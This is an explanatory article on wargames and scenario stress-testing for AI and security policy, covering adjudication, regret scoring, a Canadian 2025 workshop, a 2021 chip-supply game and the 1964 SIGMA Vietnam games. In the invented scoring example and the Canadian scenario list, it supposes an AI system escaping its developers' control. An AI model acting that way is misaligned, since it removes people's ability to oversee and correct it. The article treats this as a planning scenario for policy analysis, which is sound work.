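# Wargames as tests of policy on AI and international security

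## What a wargame is and how it can test a policy

A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions on behalf of opposing or allied actors and face the consequences. The modern form dates from the 1820s, when a Prussian officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for playing out tactical manoeuvres, and other armies soon copied them. Governments and research institutes have since used wargames to study much more than battles. In games about AI and international security, players take the roles of presidents, ministers or their advisers and respond to a crisis, which may involve a rival's AI programme, an autonomous weapon or a cyberattack. Records of how real leaders handled such crises are scarce or secret, so researchers study the decisions people make in invented ones.

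Definitions of a wargame vary slightly. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires people who make decisions, some friction that makes deciding hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) treats wargames as a method of political science. Its definition, quoted in *Article Review 157* (Tecott, 2022), combines human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that follow from the players' choices. Tecott notes that this definition doesn't require a war.

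### The parts of a game

Every game starts from a scenario, which is the invented situation, with its history, geography and balance of forces, up to the moment when the players take over. Designers give each player a role, such as the defence minister of one side, and group the roles into teams, often in separate rooms. Play then runs in moves (also called turns), each of which is one round of decisions and may represent an hour or a year of game time. During play, the organisers can introduce an inject, which is new information such as an intelligence report or a news broadcast.

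These organisers form the control team. They keep the game on schedule and focused on its question, and they play every actor not assigned to players, such as an ally, a parliament or a technology company. They also adjudicate, which means deciding what results from the players' actions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) sorts adjudication by how much freedom the adjudicator has. In rigid adjudication, rules and data determine the result, while free adjudication relies on experts' judgement. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the adjudicator overrule them. In consensual adjudication, players and adjudicators agree on the result. Caffrey's *Wargame Related Acronyms and Terms* defines adjudication to also include working out what each side would know about the effects.

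All this gives the control team a lot of power over the story. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) summarises the work of Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming scholar who regards the adjudicator as the dominant player because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees. Tecott similarly complains that adjudicators work fast and out of sight, and sometimes push a game where they want it to go. One partial remedy, which Epstein takes from the game designer Tom Mouat, is to have every participant estimate an action's odds independently and then use the median. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Epstein also had AI judges rule twice on the same 378 scripted actions, with the dice held fixed. The judges changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when they adjusted a rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 per cent when they set the number themselves. No human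 umpires took part, so the figures are weak evidence of how consistent people would be.

The game ends with a debrief, in which players explain what they thought they were doing and each team learns what the other team saw. The UK Ministry of Defence advises organisers to log lessons during play as well, because people forget many of them by the end.

### Two moves of an invented crisis

Suppose two rival states, Aldor and Brenn, are competing over AI. Aldor's intelligence service believes that Brenn is using a guarded data centre to train a system that could find weaknesses in Aldor's military networks. Five players in one room play Aldor's cabinet, and five in another play Brenn's.

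In the first move, Aldor's players weigh a public protest, a ban on chip exports and a covert entry into the data centre's network. They choose the entry, with written orders to read files and change nothing. They see this as the cautious option because they expect to learn how far the programme has got without hurting anyone.

The control team now adjudicates. Its rules give the entry a 70 per cent chance of reaching the files and, separately, a 40 per cent chance of discovery. It rolls a hundred-sided die for each and gets 35 and 22, so the entry works and Brenn discovers it. Control tells Aldor that the programme needs another five months, but doesn't mention the discovery, because Aldor would have no way of knowing about it. In an inject, control tells Brenn's players that engineers have found foreign code on machines that also run the site's cooling, and that they cannot tell whether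 the intruder meant to read files or do damage.

Brenn answers in the second move. One minister calls the intrusion ordinary espionage. Another argues that a cooling failure would destroy a year's work, and that an enemy would arrange one just before an attack. The team puts its air defences on alert and sends two warships towards Aldor's coast as a warning. Control rules that Aldor's satellites spot the ships within hours. Aldor's players think their entry went unnoticed, so they see the ships as an unprovoked military threat.

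Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Brenn escalated deliberately with its ships. Aldor's network entry was inadvertent escalation, which occurs when one side does something that it does not expect the other side to see as escalatory.

A ministry might want to know whether a hotline between the two capitals would help. Designers can give the hotline to some groups, withhold it from others and see whether Brenn's players call before they send ships. The ministry would learn very little from one run with the hotline, because the dice also affect what happens. If the second die had shown 62 instead of 22, Brenn would have found nothing and there would have been no crisis.

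### Four forms of game, and how they differ from models

Computer simulations and game-theoretic models also produce invented conflicts. In a simulation, software moves a model of the conflict forward in time and makes any choices by rules its designers wrote. Analysts can run it thousands of times. In a game-theoretic model, the analyst describes mathematically the actors, their options, what each one knows and how much each values every outcome, then works out which choices are best responses to one another.

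In a simple model of Brenn's decision, let *p* be the probability Brenn assigns to the intruder having come to commit sabotage, *L* the loss from sabotage and *c* the cost of going on alert, and assume that an alert prevents the loss. Brenn should then go on alert whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If *L* is 10 and *c* is 2, that means whenever *p* is above 20 per cent. Anyone can check the reasoning, but the analyst had to supply all three numbers. If Aldor also knows them, it will foresee the alert, and no part of the escalation will be inadvertent unless the analyst writes a misperception into the model. In a wargame, human players can misread each other without anyone having planned it. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, warn that models with built-in assumptions such as rationality or perfect information may yield "perfect, but perfectly inhuman results".

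The simplest form is the discussion exercise, or tabletop exercise, in which players talk through a scripted scenario, often with no live opponent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a bare version, the decision game, in which the players' choices feed the discussion but usually don't affect what happens next. Such an exercise can reveal that two ministries each believe the other has the authority to shut down a data centre, but it cannot show how a rival would respond. It produces the participants' reasoning; it does not compute an outcome for each choice, as a simulation would, or attach a value to it, as a game-theoretic model would. Whether this counts as a wargame is disputed. NATO Allied Command Transformation accepts a seminar without formal adjudication as long as players decide and face likely consequences, while the UK Ministry of Defence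 excludes structured discussions that lack an adversary and consequences over time.

In a free-form game with opposing teams, such as the one between Aldor and Brenn, players may propose any action they can think of, and the control team judges what follows, perhaps with dice. In a variant called the matrix game, players argue for and against an action's success before the ruling. Free-form games are good at revealing misreadings and options that the designers had not considered. Players can invent an option or change their minds about what they want during play, whereas a simulation is limited to programmed actions and a game-theoretic analyst has to fix the options and values before solving anything. However, no two runs of a free-form game are alike, and much of the outcome depends on who adjudicates.

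A rule-based game limits players' choices. In Island Intercept, a game about cyber operations around Taiwan that Reddie and colleagues describe, players for the United States and China hold cards that list each cyber capability with its costs and its likelihood of success, and an umpire rolls dice. Because every group faces the same costs and odds, designers can compare how different groups spend the same resources. The results depend on those costs, and if the cyber cards cost little, people will play them. A rule-based game may use the same combat tables as a simulation, but people choose the moves. Like a game-theoretic model, it lists options and goals, but designers observe what players do instead of assuming they will find the best move.

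An experimental game repeats one scenario with many groups and varies a single feature, called the treatment, between them. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano varied two features in a cyber escalation game that Reddie and colleagues discuss. They wrote four briefing packets, which differed in whether the crisis began with a cyberattack and whether the player had a cyber response available. More than 250 people played against a scripted opponent, including students, officials and military officers. This design can show whether the treatment changed behaviour in that scenario, which none of the other forms can do with much confidence. Like a simulation, an experimental game is repeated, but far fewer times and with people making each choice. It can also test predictions derived from a game-theoretic model.

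When the opponent is scripted, players who cannot change the course of events may care less about them, and the researcher never sees how a live opponent would respond. Reddie and colleagues describe a three-way tension between analytical usefulness, realism and player engagement, and note that each extra option on the menu raises the number of players needed for a statistically significant result. The number of players can also overstate the sample size. In slides for ISODARCO (2024), a school on disarmament and conflict, Andrew Reddie lists the whole game, the player within a game and the player within a round as possible units of analysis. If forty people play in eight teams and each team makes one joint decision, the researcher has eight decisions to compare.

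### Measuring escalation

Researchers usually measure escalation with a ranked ladder of actions. A researcher might put a protest on rung one, an export ban on two, a covert network entry on three, a military alert on four and a limited strike on five, and then score each game by the highest rung that a team reached. The score is easy to read, but it doesn't show the distance between rungs. The step from alert to strike is surely larger than the step from protest to ban. The ladder also assumes that both sides would rank the actions in the same order. Aldor would put a covert network entry near the bottom, while Brenn would put it close to an attack. A single ladder can't record this disagreement, which produced their crisis.

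A researcher can count the escalatory actions each team takes, or report the share of teams that take any. This only partly avoids the ranking problem, since someone must still decide which actions count as escalatory. Jensen and Valeriano used the simplest version, recording whether each player responded in an escalatory way. In a raw count, three protests outweigh one missile strike. Longer games also produce more actions, and players will probably choose force more often from a menu with six forceful options and two conciliatory ones than from an evenly split menu. Reddie and colleagues leave open whether players who pick from a menu behave like players who can write in any response.

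Neither a ladder nor a count records an option that a team argued over for an hour and then rejected. To capture it, researchers code the discussion by recording what players say and marking each passage for themes such as fear of a first strike or concern for an ally. According to Epstein, Downes-Martin considers the reasoning behind decisions a more valuable product than the decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that collecting it is tiring and recommends at least one or two analysts for every team. Coding also misses whatever players leave unsaid and gives extra weight to the most talkative person in the room. Because it depends on the coder's judgement, two people should code the same transcript separately and report how often they agree.

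To identify inadvertent escalation, designers also need to know what the side that acted expected. Before the adjudication, they can ask Aldor's players to write down how they think Brenn would interpret the network entry if it came to light. Brenn's players then record how they did interpret it, and designers measure the gap between the two answers.

### What a game is for

RAND Europe's *A focus on gaming for research* lists education, exploring a policy problem and stress-testing strategies among the uses of games. In 1966, Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised that a single game should aim mainly either to give commanders experience of making decisions or to give them information for decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence still quotes this advice.

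Each purpose calls for design choices that spoil the evidence for another. In a training game, the control team steers play towards the lesson. Tecott gives the example of a teacher who wants students to leave with a healthier concern that conventional fighting could turn nuclear. If eight out of ten classes then reach the nuclear threshold, the figure reflects the lesson plan and shouldn't be cited as a finding about leaders. A game that explores a problem leaves players free to redefine it, which makes its runs hard to compare. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors that broad questions tend to yield topics for later analysis, while focused ones yield more specific hypotheses. An experiment built to test such a hypothesis gives players a short menu of options and a scripted enemy, so it is unlikely to reveal an option that nobody had thought of.

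A game that compares policies also has to put each option through the same crisis, preferably several times, with players trying to make it succeed and opponents trying to defeat it. The UK Ministry of Defence recounts a case that came fairly close to this. At the end of the Cold War, FMC Corporation, an American maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned a game to assess a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The players could not reach a deal and concluded that another partner would suit the firm better. The head of the company disagreed, so they replayed the game several times from different assumptions and got the same answer. But a ranking of options from one crisis may not hold in another, which is why designers run the same options through several scenarios, a practice called wind-tunnelling.

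How much a sponsor can rely on the result also depends on whether anyone can check it outside the game. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British wargame of a German war against France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Staff officers could compare that finding with the actual supply of ships. But a finding that a hotline would have stopped Brenn from sending its warships depends on how ten people behaved in two rooms. Short of a real crisis, the only way to test it is to run the game again with other people.

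## Testing policy options across several scenarios

Replaying a game with other people still tests a policy in only one scenario. Wind-tunnelling tests it in several. The method comes from scenario planning, in which an organisation writes several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Kees van der Heijden, who had worked on scenarios at the oil company Shell, popularised the wind-tunnel comparison in the 1990s. The strategy is like a model aircraft, and the scenarios are like the conditions in which engineers test it. Britain's Government Office for Science includes a version, called policy stress-testing, in *The Futures Toolkit*, which it presents as 12 tools for policies that must last decades, when past trends are a poor guide.

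### How the procedure works

Organisers begin by fixing the options, each specific enough that two groups would carry it out in roughly the same way. "Cooperate more with the rival" can mean almost anything, so it can't fail a test the way "Tell the rival within 24 hours of any serious AI accident" can. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) also advises officials to develop their options properly before testing them. The British worksheet, *Policy Stress-testing*, has facilitators introduce the scenarios before the group settles its options. This is convenient in a workshop, but it lets people write options to suit the scenarios they have just heard.

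The scenarios should differ on facts that the government cannot yet know and that would change which option is best. If each option has the same result in two scenarios, one of those scenarios is redundant. Officials can use existing scenarios instead of writing their own. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the Government Office for Science has published five scenarios for AI in 2030 for testing policy. They range from slow progress and less disruption than expected to a take-off in AI capabilities.

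The group then tests every option in every scenario, by playing it out or talking it through. The Government Office for Science's template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), is a grid with options down the side and scenarios across the top. The group marks each cell "robust", "modify" or "will not work". An option is robust if it does acceptably in all or most scenarios.

If an option fails, the group should write down why and what the government would have seen beforehand, because the reason is more useful than the verdict. DPMC wants the exercise to identify events that should trigger a change of policy and ways to watch for them. It also warns of confirmation bias when people apply their options to the scenarios. Officials who wrote a policy will tend to find reasons why it works, so it makes sense to have someone else look for ways it could fail. Afterwards the group revises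 the options and tests them again in all the scenarios, because a change that fixes an option in one scenario may make it fail in another.

Testing policy options across several scenarios can be quick. The Environment Agency's *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) describes a two-hour session on the agency's environmental monitoring plans, such as networks of sensors reporting in real time. The agency borrowed its scenarios from an earlier government report on wireless technology. Two hours of discussion may well be enough for sensors, since nobody is likely to see a sensor network as a threat and retaliate.

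### An invented example

Aldor and Brenn, the two rival states from the earlier example, illustrate how the grid works. All the numbers here are invented. Aldor's intelligence service reports that Brenn is ahead in AI, and Aldor's cabinet is considering three options. It could sabotage Brenn's programme, which some strategists have proposed for the United States and China. It could harden its own systems against attack. Or it could set up a joint channel through which each government warns the other of AI incidents.

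The cabinet doesn't know which of three scenarios it is in. Brenn's lead may be real, it may be overstated, or an AI system may be about to escape its developers' control. Officials score each option out of 10 in each scenario for how safe it leaves Aldor.

| Option | Lead is real | Lead is overstated | AI system escapes control | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 7 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 8 |
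| Hardening | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 | 3 |
| Incident channel | 2 | 7 | 9 | 6.0 | 5 |

Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same scenario. If the lead is real, the best score is 7, so sabotage has a regret of 0, hardening 2 and the channel 5. In the same order, the regrets are 6, 1 and 0 if the lead is overstated, and 8, 3 and 0 if an AI system escapes control. Hardening's regret is never more than 3, so a cabinet that wants to keep its largest possible regret small should choose it, while one that goes by average regret should choose the channel.

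Neither rule is simply correct. The plain average treats the three scenarios as equally likely, which nobody in Aldor has grounds to believe. Suppose the cabinet puts the probability of a real lead at *p* and splits the rest evenly between the other two scenarios. The expected scores are 1 + 6*p* for sabotage, 6 − *p* for hardening and 8 − 6*p* for the channel. The channel is best while *p* is below 40 per cent, and hardening is best from there to about 71 per cent. Sabotage is best only above that, so on these scores a minister who argues for it is claiming to be quite sure that Brenn's lead is real.

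Regret appeals to people who face this kind of uncertainty because it needs no probabilities. However, removing an option can change how the others rank, even if neither rule recommended it. If the cabinet removes sabotage from the list, the best score under a real lead drops from 7 to 5, and the channel's largest regret falls from 5 to 3. Hardening's largest regret stays at 3, so the two options now tie. Anyone who can add an extreme option to the list can therefore influence the result.

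A simpler rule is to set a pass mark. If 5 counts as acceptable, hardening passes in all three scenarios, the channel in two and sabotage in one. This is close to the British grid's three verdicts. A pass mark hides the difference between a 6 and a 9, which matters a lot if the scenario is an AI system out of control.

### What a live opponent changes

Aldor's officials produced these scores by talking among themselves. They gave hardening a 5 under a real lead because they thought Brenn would ignore a defensive measure. Suppose the organisers then put five people in another room to play Brenn. These players see Aldor disconnecting its military networks and moving its data centres underground, and they conclude that Aldor expects retaliation and must therefore be planning an attack. They put Brenn's forces on alert, and the control team cuts hardening's score under a real lead from 5 to 1.

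Hardening's average falls to 4.3 and its largest regret rises to 6, so the channel now does better under both rules. The channel also scores higher in every scenario, with 2, 7 and 9 against hardening's 1, 6 and 6, so the choice between these two options no longer depends on the rule or the probabilities.

The answer changed because the players introduced a misreading that the officials had not discussed. Human opponents are most useful for testing options whose success depends on how others interpret them. They are less useful for estimating, for example, how long it would take to patch a power station.

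A single alarmed team is only one observation. If the organisers ran that cell of the grid four times and three of the Brenn teams took the hardening calmly, the scores would be 5, 5, 5 and 1, averaging 4. Hardening's largest regret would be 3 again, and it would again beat the channel under that rule. The cabinet would also learn that one of the four runs had a very bad outcome, which the average alone would not show.

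Aldor could then revise the option, for example by announcing its hardening programme to Brenn through the incident channel before starting work. The organisers can't score this combination by adding the two earlier scores, since Brenn's players might take the announcement as reassurance or as a trick. They would have to play it in all three scenarios. The number of games grows quickly, since three options in three scenarios make nine cells, and playing each cell four times takes 36 games.

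### The Canadian exercise of 2025

Organisers often discuss scenarios instead of playing them, partly because of cost. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on AI and national security. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) is CIGI's account of the workshop.

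They built their scenarios from three uncertainties. AI capabilities could follow five paths to 2030, from a stall to exponential growth. People could either control the systems reliably or not. And there could be many developers at the frontier, two close rivals or one leader. Five times two times three gives 30 combinations, from which they selected five:

- AI stalls at about its current level but becomes more controllable, and many more people use it.
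- AI is very capable and close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks), and one more breakthrough could take it there.
- Two or more rivals each control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- One company or state controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody can control the superintelligence that somebody has built.

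The scenarios differ in ways that matter to a government, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme and neglected futures, and three of the five involve superintelligence by 2030. They included controllable superintelligence, which they thought highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. An action that helps in "most scenarios" therefore helps in most of a set that leans heavily towards superintelligence. The scenarios also vary the technology much more than the politics. They mostly leave out a list of other variables, including the state of alliances and the balance between cyber attack and defence.

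The workshop split both of the controllable futures in two, so it discussed seven versions of the five futures. Participants who considered a stall concluded that the spread of existing AI would transform national security even without further breakthroughs. Several people named nuclear confrontation as the main danger of a superintelligence under American control, perhaps because an adversary would attack before the gap in power grew too wide. Some regarded the United States as an ally whose values would reduce the risks. But participants found no benefits in Chinese control, and some described it as the worst thing that could happen.

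That contrast may reflect a real difference between the two governments, but nobody at the workshop had to play China. A team in that role, with its own objectives, would have had to explain why Beijing wanted the system and what it feared from everyone else. It might also have worried about an American strike. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report one suggestion that a nation controlling a superintelligence could pretend to destroy it and carry on in secret. An opposing team could have tried that against a proposed verification scheme, and the organisers would have seen whether the scheme detected the deception.

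The policy results are two lists. The first has 11 "no regrets" actions, which would probably help in most or all of the futures. They include tougher cyber defences, incident monitoring, protection for whistleblowers, and stores of knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. The second list has "necessary bets", which are actions that would be needed in one particular future, such as developing the ability to stop anyone in the world from creating a superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it.

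Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend starting on both lists as soon as possible, rather than following the usual advice to adopt the first and keep the second in reserve, because AI could advance suddenly and the stakes are so high. Starting early makes sense for actions that take years to prepare, such as negotiating a treaty. But some of the bets conflict. For a stall, they recommend removing regulatory obstacles and promoting rapid adoption of AI. For the world on the edge of AGI, they want joint international limits on adoption, so that machines don't displace people from decision-making. Promoting rapid adoption may make those limits much harder to achieve.

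It is also unclear whether everything on the "no regrets" list belongs there. One item encourages widespread adoption of reliable AI tools, while keeping unreliable ones out of critical systems. Yet Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue that people could gradually lose control of the economy and politics even if every system did what its user wanted. In a proper wind tunnel test, widespread adoption would probably be rated "modify" for that future. Limits on AI in key military decisions appear on both the "no regrets" list and the list of bets. On the second list, they come with protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", which are meant to prevent sudden shifts in the balance of power.

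The term "no regrets" is also used more loosely than "regret" was in the scoring example. A no-regret option is an action worth taking whichever explanation of the crisis proves true. Hardening had some regret in all three of Aldor's scenarios, but officials might still have called it a no-regret option because it was better than doing nothing. RAND, an American research institute, drew up lists of no-regret actions after its exercises on a sudden AI crisis. These lists identify actions worth taking but don't rank them, and a minister with a limited budget needs a ranking.

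The workshop did not really compare policy options. The published account describes no fixed set of policies that every group tested, no scores and no opposing team. Groups proposed responses to the scenario they were given, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota afterwards looked across the scenarios to sort potential actions. They chose actions for their potential effectiveness and did not rule any out as politically unrealistic. They describe the costs as "relatively modest" but do not estimate them, and they call their findings preliminary.

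The best evidence of robustness in the account is that some proposals came up in several scenarios. Archives of knowledge came up in the discussions of near-AGI, a single American superintelligence and an uncontrollable superintelligence. International verification came up in those of near-AGI, two rival states and an uncontrollable system. This evidence is modest because the participants had all read the same background paper, but the recurring proposals would make a reasonable starting list for an exercise that, unlike this one, fixed its options and tested each one in every scenario.

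### The semiconductor game of 2021

By contrast, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, ran a game with live opponents whose actions had consequences, but with only one scenario. CNAS's *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) describes the game, which was held virtually in April 2021 with 30 senior people from government, industry and civil society. One team played an American interagency task force, and the other two played coordinating committees for China and Taiwan.

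The scenario concerned Taiwan's semiconductor industry. CNAS (2022) put Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing at 92 per cent. The scenario opened in January 2025, after a political crisis between Washington and Beijing over American support for Taiwan. Three factories belonging to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, then halted production for two months because their manufacturing code had been corrupted. Engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a software failure or a cyberattack. The shutdown caused a global shortage of the most advanced chips.

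The teams played four one-year moves, taking the game to 2029. For every action, a team had to name a target and an intended effect. China's players could, for example, launch a cyber operation against the air filters of a TSMC factory to stop it making a particular generation of chip. Teams could act alone or together. Random events represented the behaviour of countries and companies that nobody played.

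CNAS staff adjudicated the players' moves using rules based on a simple model of the chip industry. Five indices tracked public sentiment, the technology in use in each country, the financial health of companies, chip output and chip demand. A change in public sentiment could alter the resources a team had for its later moves. A bad decision in the first year could therefore still hurt the players in the third, which was not the case in the Ottawa workshop.

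China's team combined many kinds of pressure short of war. According to the full report, which Zafar quotes in *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*, the team offered foreign companies conditional access to Chinese markets, recruited skilled foreigners and restricted Taiwan's farm exports. It also bought stakes in TSMC and in ASML, the Dutch firm that makes essential chipmaking machines. It used military force to support these measures or distract attention from them.

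More surprisingly, the two partners also clashed. The American team had assumed that Taiwan would go along with its strategy. It tried to negotiate technology sharing and advanced chip factories outside Taiwan, but according to Zafar, the talks failed and damaged relations. Taiwan's team wanted to keep the factories at home because American dependence on them gave Washington a reason to defend the island. It also tried to make China more dependent on TSMC, partly for leverage over Beijing. According to an article that CNAS (2022) carried, Taiwan's players feared a brain drain and resisted when the American team wanted to bring Taiwan's chip engineers to safety in the United States.

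CNAS concluded from the game that Taiwan will try to remain the dominant manufacturer and that China will probably use mixed coercion short of war. It also found that American and Taiwanese interests differ in ways China can exploit, and that neither Taiwan nor the United States can stop the coercion alone.

The third of these has the best support from play, because it came from a clash between two teams that were supposed to be friends. The fourth is weaker than it looks, because the rules gave joint actions a better chance of success than solitary ones. The rules reasonably assumed that partners share resources and that measures such as sanctions work better with allies, which gave players who understood this a reason to cooperate. Becca Wasser, a co-author of the report, said in the CNAS article that whatever the Americans tried alone "really fell flat", but that was partly a result of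 the rules.

Another objection concerns the scenario. The Global Taiwan Institute's *In the Taiwan Strait, Semiconductors are Secondary* (2022) accepts that Taiwan is central to the chip supply chain but argues that the report neglects the history of the dispute and so overstates the role of technology. A game that opens with a chip shortage and scores chip output will direct players' attention to chips. One run can't show whether players would care as much about chip factories in a crisis over, say, a declaration of independence.

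CNAS acknowledges that a single game represents one possible future and doesn't predict anything, and says the researchers supplemented the play with research on how the three countries really behave. The organisers could easily have varied the cause of the corrupted code. By testing the same American options in two versions of the game, one with an accident and one with a Chinese attack, they could have seen which options depended on getting the cause right. Testing three options once against each cause would take six games, or 180 places at 30 people a game.

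### The chip controls that followed

In October 2022, nine months after the report appeared, the United States restricted sales of high-performance chips to China. Collins and Erickson (2023) note in *Silicon Hegemon* that the controls also cover the machinery and human assistance used to make such chips. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* describes how, to hold back China's AI and supercomputing, the American government combined legal tools that it had previously used separately. These tools include foreign direct product rules, which extend American licensing to certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology.

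The game was about Chinese coercion of Taiwan and how to counter it. Its recommendations, as CNAS summarises them, included better planning across the American government, more cooperation with Taiwan and more talks with other countries that have a stake in the industry. The controls were meant to deny China a capability, and Washington announced them on its own, so they should not be treated as the game's advice put into practice. The Netherlands and Japan added restrictions on chipmaking equipment in 2023, which fits the game's emphasis on partners, although American rules already applied to some foreign companies without their governments' agreement.

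The controls work against the strategy of Taiwan's players, who wanted China to depend more on TSMC. A Chinese company that cannot legally buy TSMC's best chips has less to lose if TSMC stops making them, and more reason to support a domestic supplier. If Taiwan's real government thinks as those players did, the controls conflict with part of its security policy, which would be the kind of divergence between partners that the game revealed.

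Later events fit less well with the finding about factories abroad. The report advised Washington not to expect much enthusiasm in Taiwan for moving advanced production. TSMC was already building a plant in Arizona, and in December 2022 it announced a second one in Phoenix. The Atlantic Council's *US China Semiconductor Standoff* (2023) cites that decision as an example of the large investments companies were making under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law that subsidises chip factories. A second plant is still much less than the broad relocation that Taiwan's players refused. But the game had no team for TSMC. Its Taiwanese players acted as a government committee concerned with national survival, while the real decision also belonged to a company that had customers in America and could receive a subsidy.

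## Cold War crisis games and what happened afterwards

One way to check a wargame is to compare it with what later happens. Games about AI are too recent for this, and most of the crises they describe haven't occurred. Cold War games are old enough, and the United States has declassified records of many of them. The best known are the SIGMA games on Vietnam, played between 1962 and 1967. In 1964, the Joint War Games Agency, which organised crisis games for the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the American armed services), ran two SIGMA games to test whether the United States should bomb North Vietnam.

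### The policy and the first game

By early 1964 the government of South Vietnam was losing ground to the Viet Cong, communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, the head of policy planning at the State Department, wanted to pressure the North. Ford recounts in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that Rostow thought a credible threat to bomb the North's industry would make its leader, Ho Chi Minh, order the Viet Cong to cut back, because Ho now had "an industrial complex to protect".

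A group of intelligence officers led by Robert Johnson, who worked under Rostow, studied this idea before anyone tested it in a game. In March 1964 the group reported that bombing would not work. It argued that North Vietnam's government cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about its factories, so it would endure the damage and escalate in response. The group also warned that bombing would make it harder for the United States to back out.

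In a simple model of the disagreement, Hanoi gives in once the damage it expects, *D*, is greater than the value it puts on winning, *V*. Air planners could estimate *D* from lists of targets, but Rostow disagreed with Johnson's group mainly about *V*, which could not be estimated that way.

SIGMA I-64 tested the policy against a live opponent from 6 to 9 April. According to the Hoover Institution's catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, three teams of about 15 people played two moves with free adjudication. Blue played the United States, Red played North Vietnam and its allies, and the third was the control team. Most players were officers between lieutenant colonel and brigadier general, or civilians of similar rank. Some of the Blue players firmly believed that air power could win the war.

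Blue bombed the North, and Red sent more troops into the South. By the end, the North had suffered heavy damage but was still increasing its military pressure. Blue had two main options left, both bad. It could greatly expand the war, which might bring in China as had happened in Korea, or start to de-escalate and lose credibility. One conclusion from the game was that air power would have little effect on the Viet Cong because they needed only about 15 tons of supplies a day, a figure analysts could have checked without a game.

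General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, attended the critique on the last day and angrily claimed that the game had been rigged. Ford, a CIA officer who had taken part, had nearly the opposite complaint. He and a colleague told the director of the CIA that players had too easily assumed that attacks would weaken the North's ability to support the war or persuade it to call off the Viet Cong, who drew most of their strength from inside the South. They also thought the game had understated opposition from the American public, Congress and other countries. If they were right, bombing failed in the game even though the game's assumptions favored it.

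### The September game

SIGMA II-64 took place at the Pentagon from 8 to 17 September, about a month after clashes in the Gulf of Tonkin led Congress to authorise the use of force. This time many of the players would also advise President Lyndon Johnson on the real decision. Blue included LeMay, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the CIA director John McCone, who hated wargames and came to only one session. Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, played Ho Chi Minh.

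The list of players is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) names General Earle Wheeler as head of the North Vietnamese team and calls him chief of staff of the Army. But Wheeler was chairman of the Joint Chiefs by September, and other records place him on the American side. The new chief of staff of the Army, General Harold Johnson, did play on the North Vietnamese team, so the newspaper may have confused the two men or the two games.

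The organisers wrote a scenario of future events up to 12 April 1965, when the players took over. In its opening move, Blue partially mobilised American forces and sent an infantry division and an airborne brigade to South Vietnam. The commander in the Pacific asked for permission to use tactical nuclear weapons in extreme cases, and his superiors in the game refused. Red avoided fighting the American forces directly and worked to undermine the South Vietnamese government and Thailand's support for the Americans, while the Viet Cong shelled airfields and China moved a division into North Vietnam.

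Blue then called up six more divisions and launched an air offensive. Control ruled that the offensive had destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the game's original list. Red improved its air defences and publicised the horror of the raids. In the next session, Blue mined Haiphong harbour and bombed airfields, bridges and the North's only machine-tool plant, but troops kept moving south. Red later leaked to the world's press that the Americans might use nuclear weapons, and its forces overran an American battalion in Laos.

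Bombing hadn't brought victory any closer when play stopped. Blue was planning landings in North Vietnam and air strikes on China, and its members disagreed about using nuclear weapons against Chinese targets.

LeMay and those who agreed with him wanted a short and much heavier air campaign, and he proposed one lasting 16 days. In SIGMA II, Blue hit everything on the target list and Red carried on. This was only partial evidence against LeMay's approach, because the American officials playing Hanoi had to guess how much damage the real government would accept, and a different Red team might have given in.

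### What officials did with the results

*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that LeMay, Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, all attacked the games as useless and biased. One complaint was that they gave too little weight to air power. McNamara also thought that they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. That was a poor reason to dismiss them, because damage calculations left out Hanoi's willingness to suffer, which was central to the dispute.

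George Ball, the under secretary of state, took the opposite view. After the first game he asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, why Washington was still considering air strikes when a game had just shown them to be ineffective. In October he sent Rusk, McNamara and Bundy a memorandum that Ford describes as a searching 67-page critique of bombing. According to the State Department's *370. Editorial Note*, it set out four options: carry on as before, take over the war, mount an air offensive against the North, or work for a political settlement. Ford also cites the journalist David Halberstam's account that Ball got much of his material from the report by Johnson's group, so the games don't fully explain his dissent.

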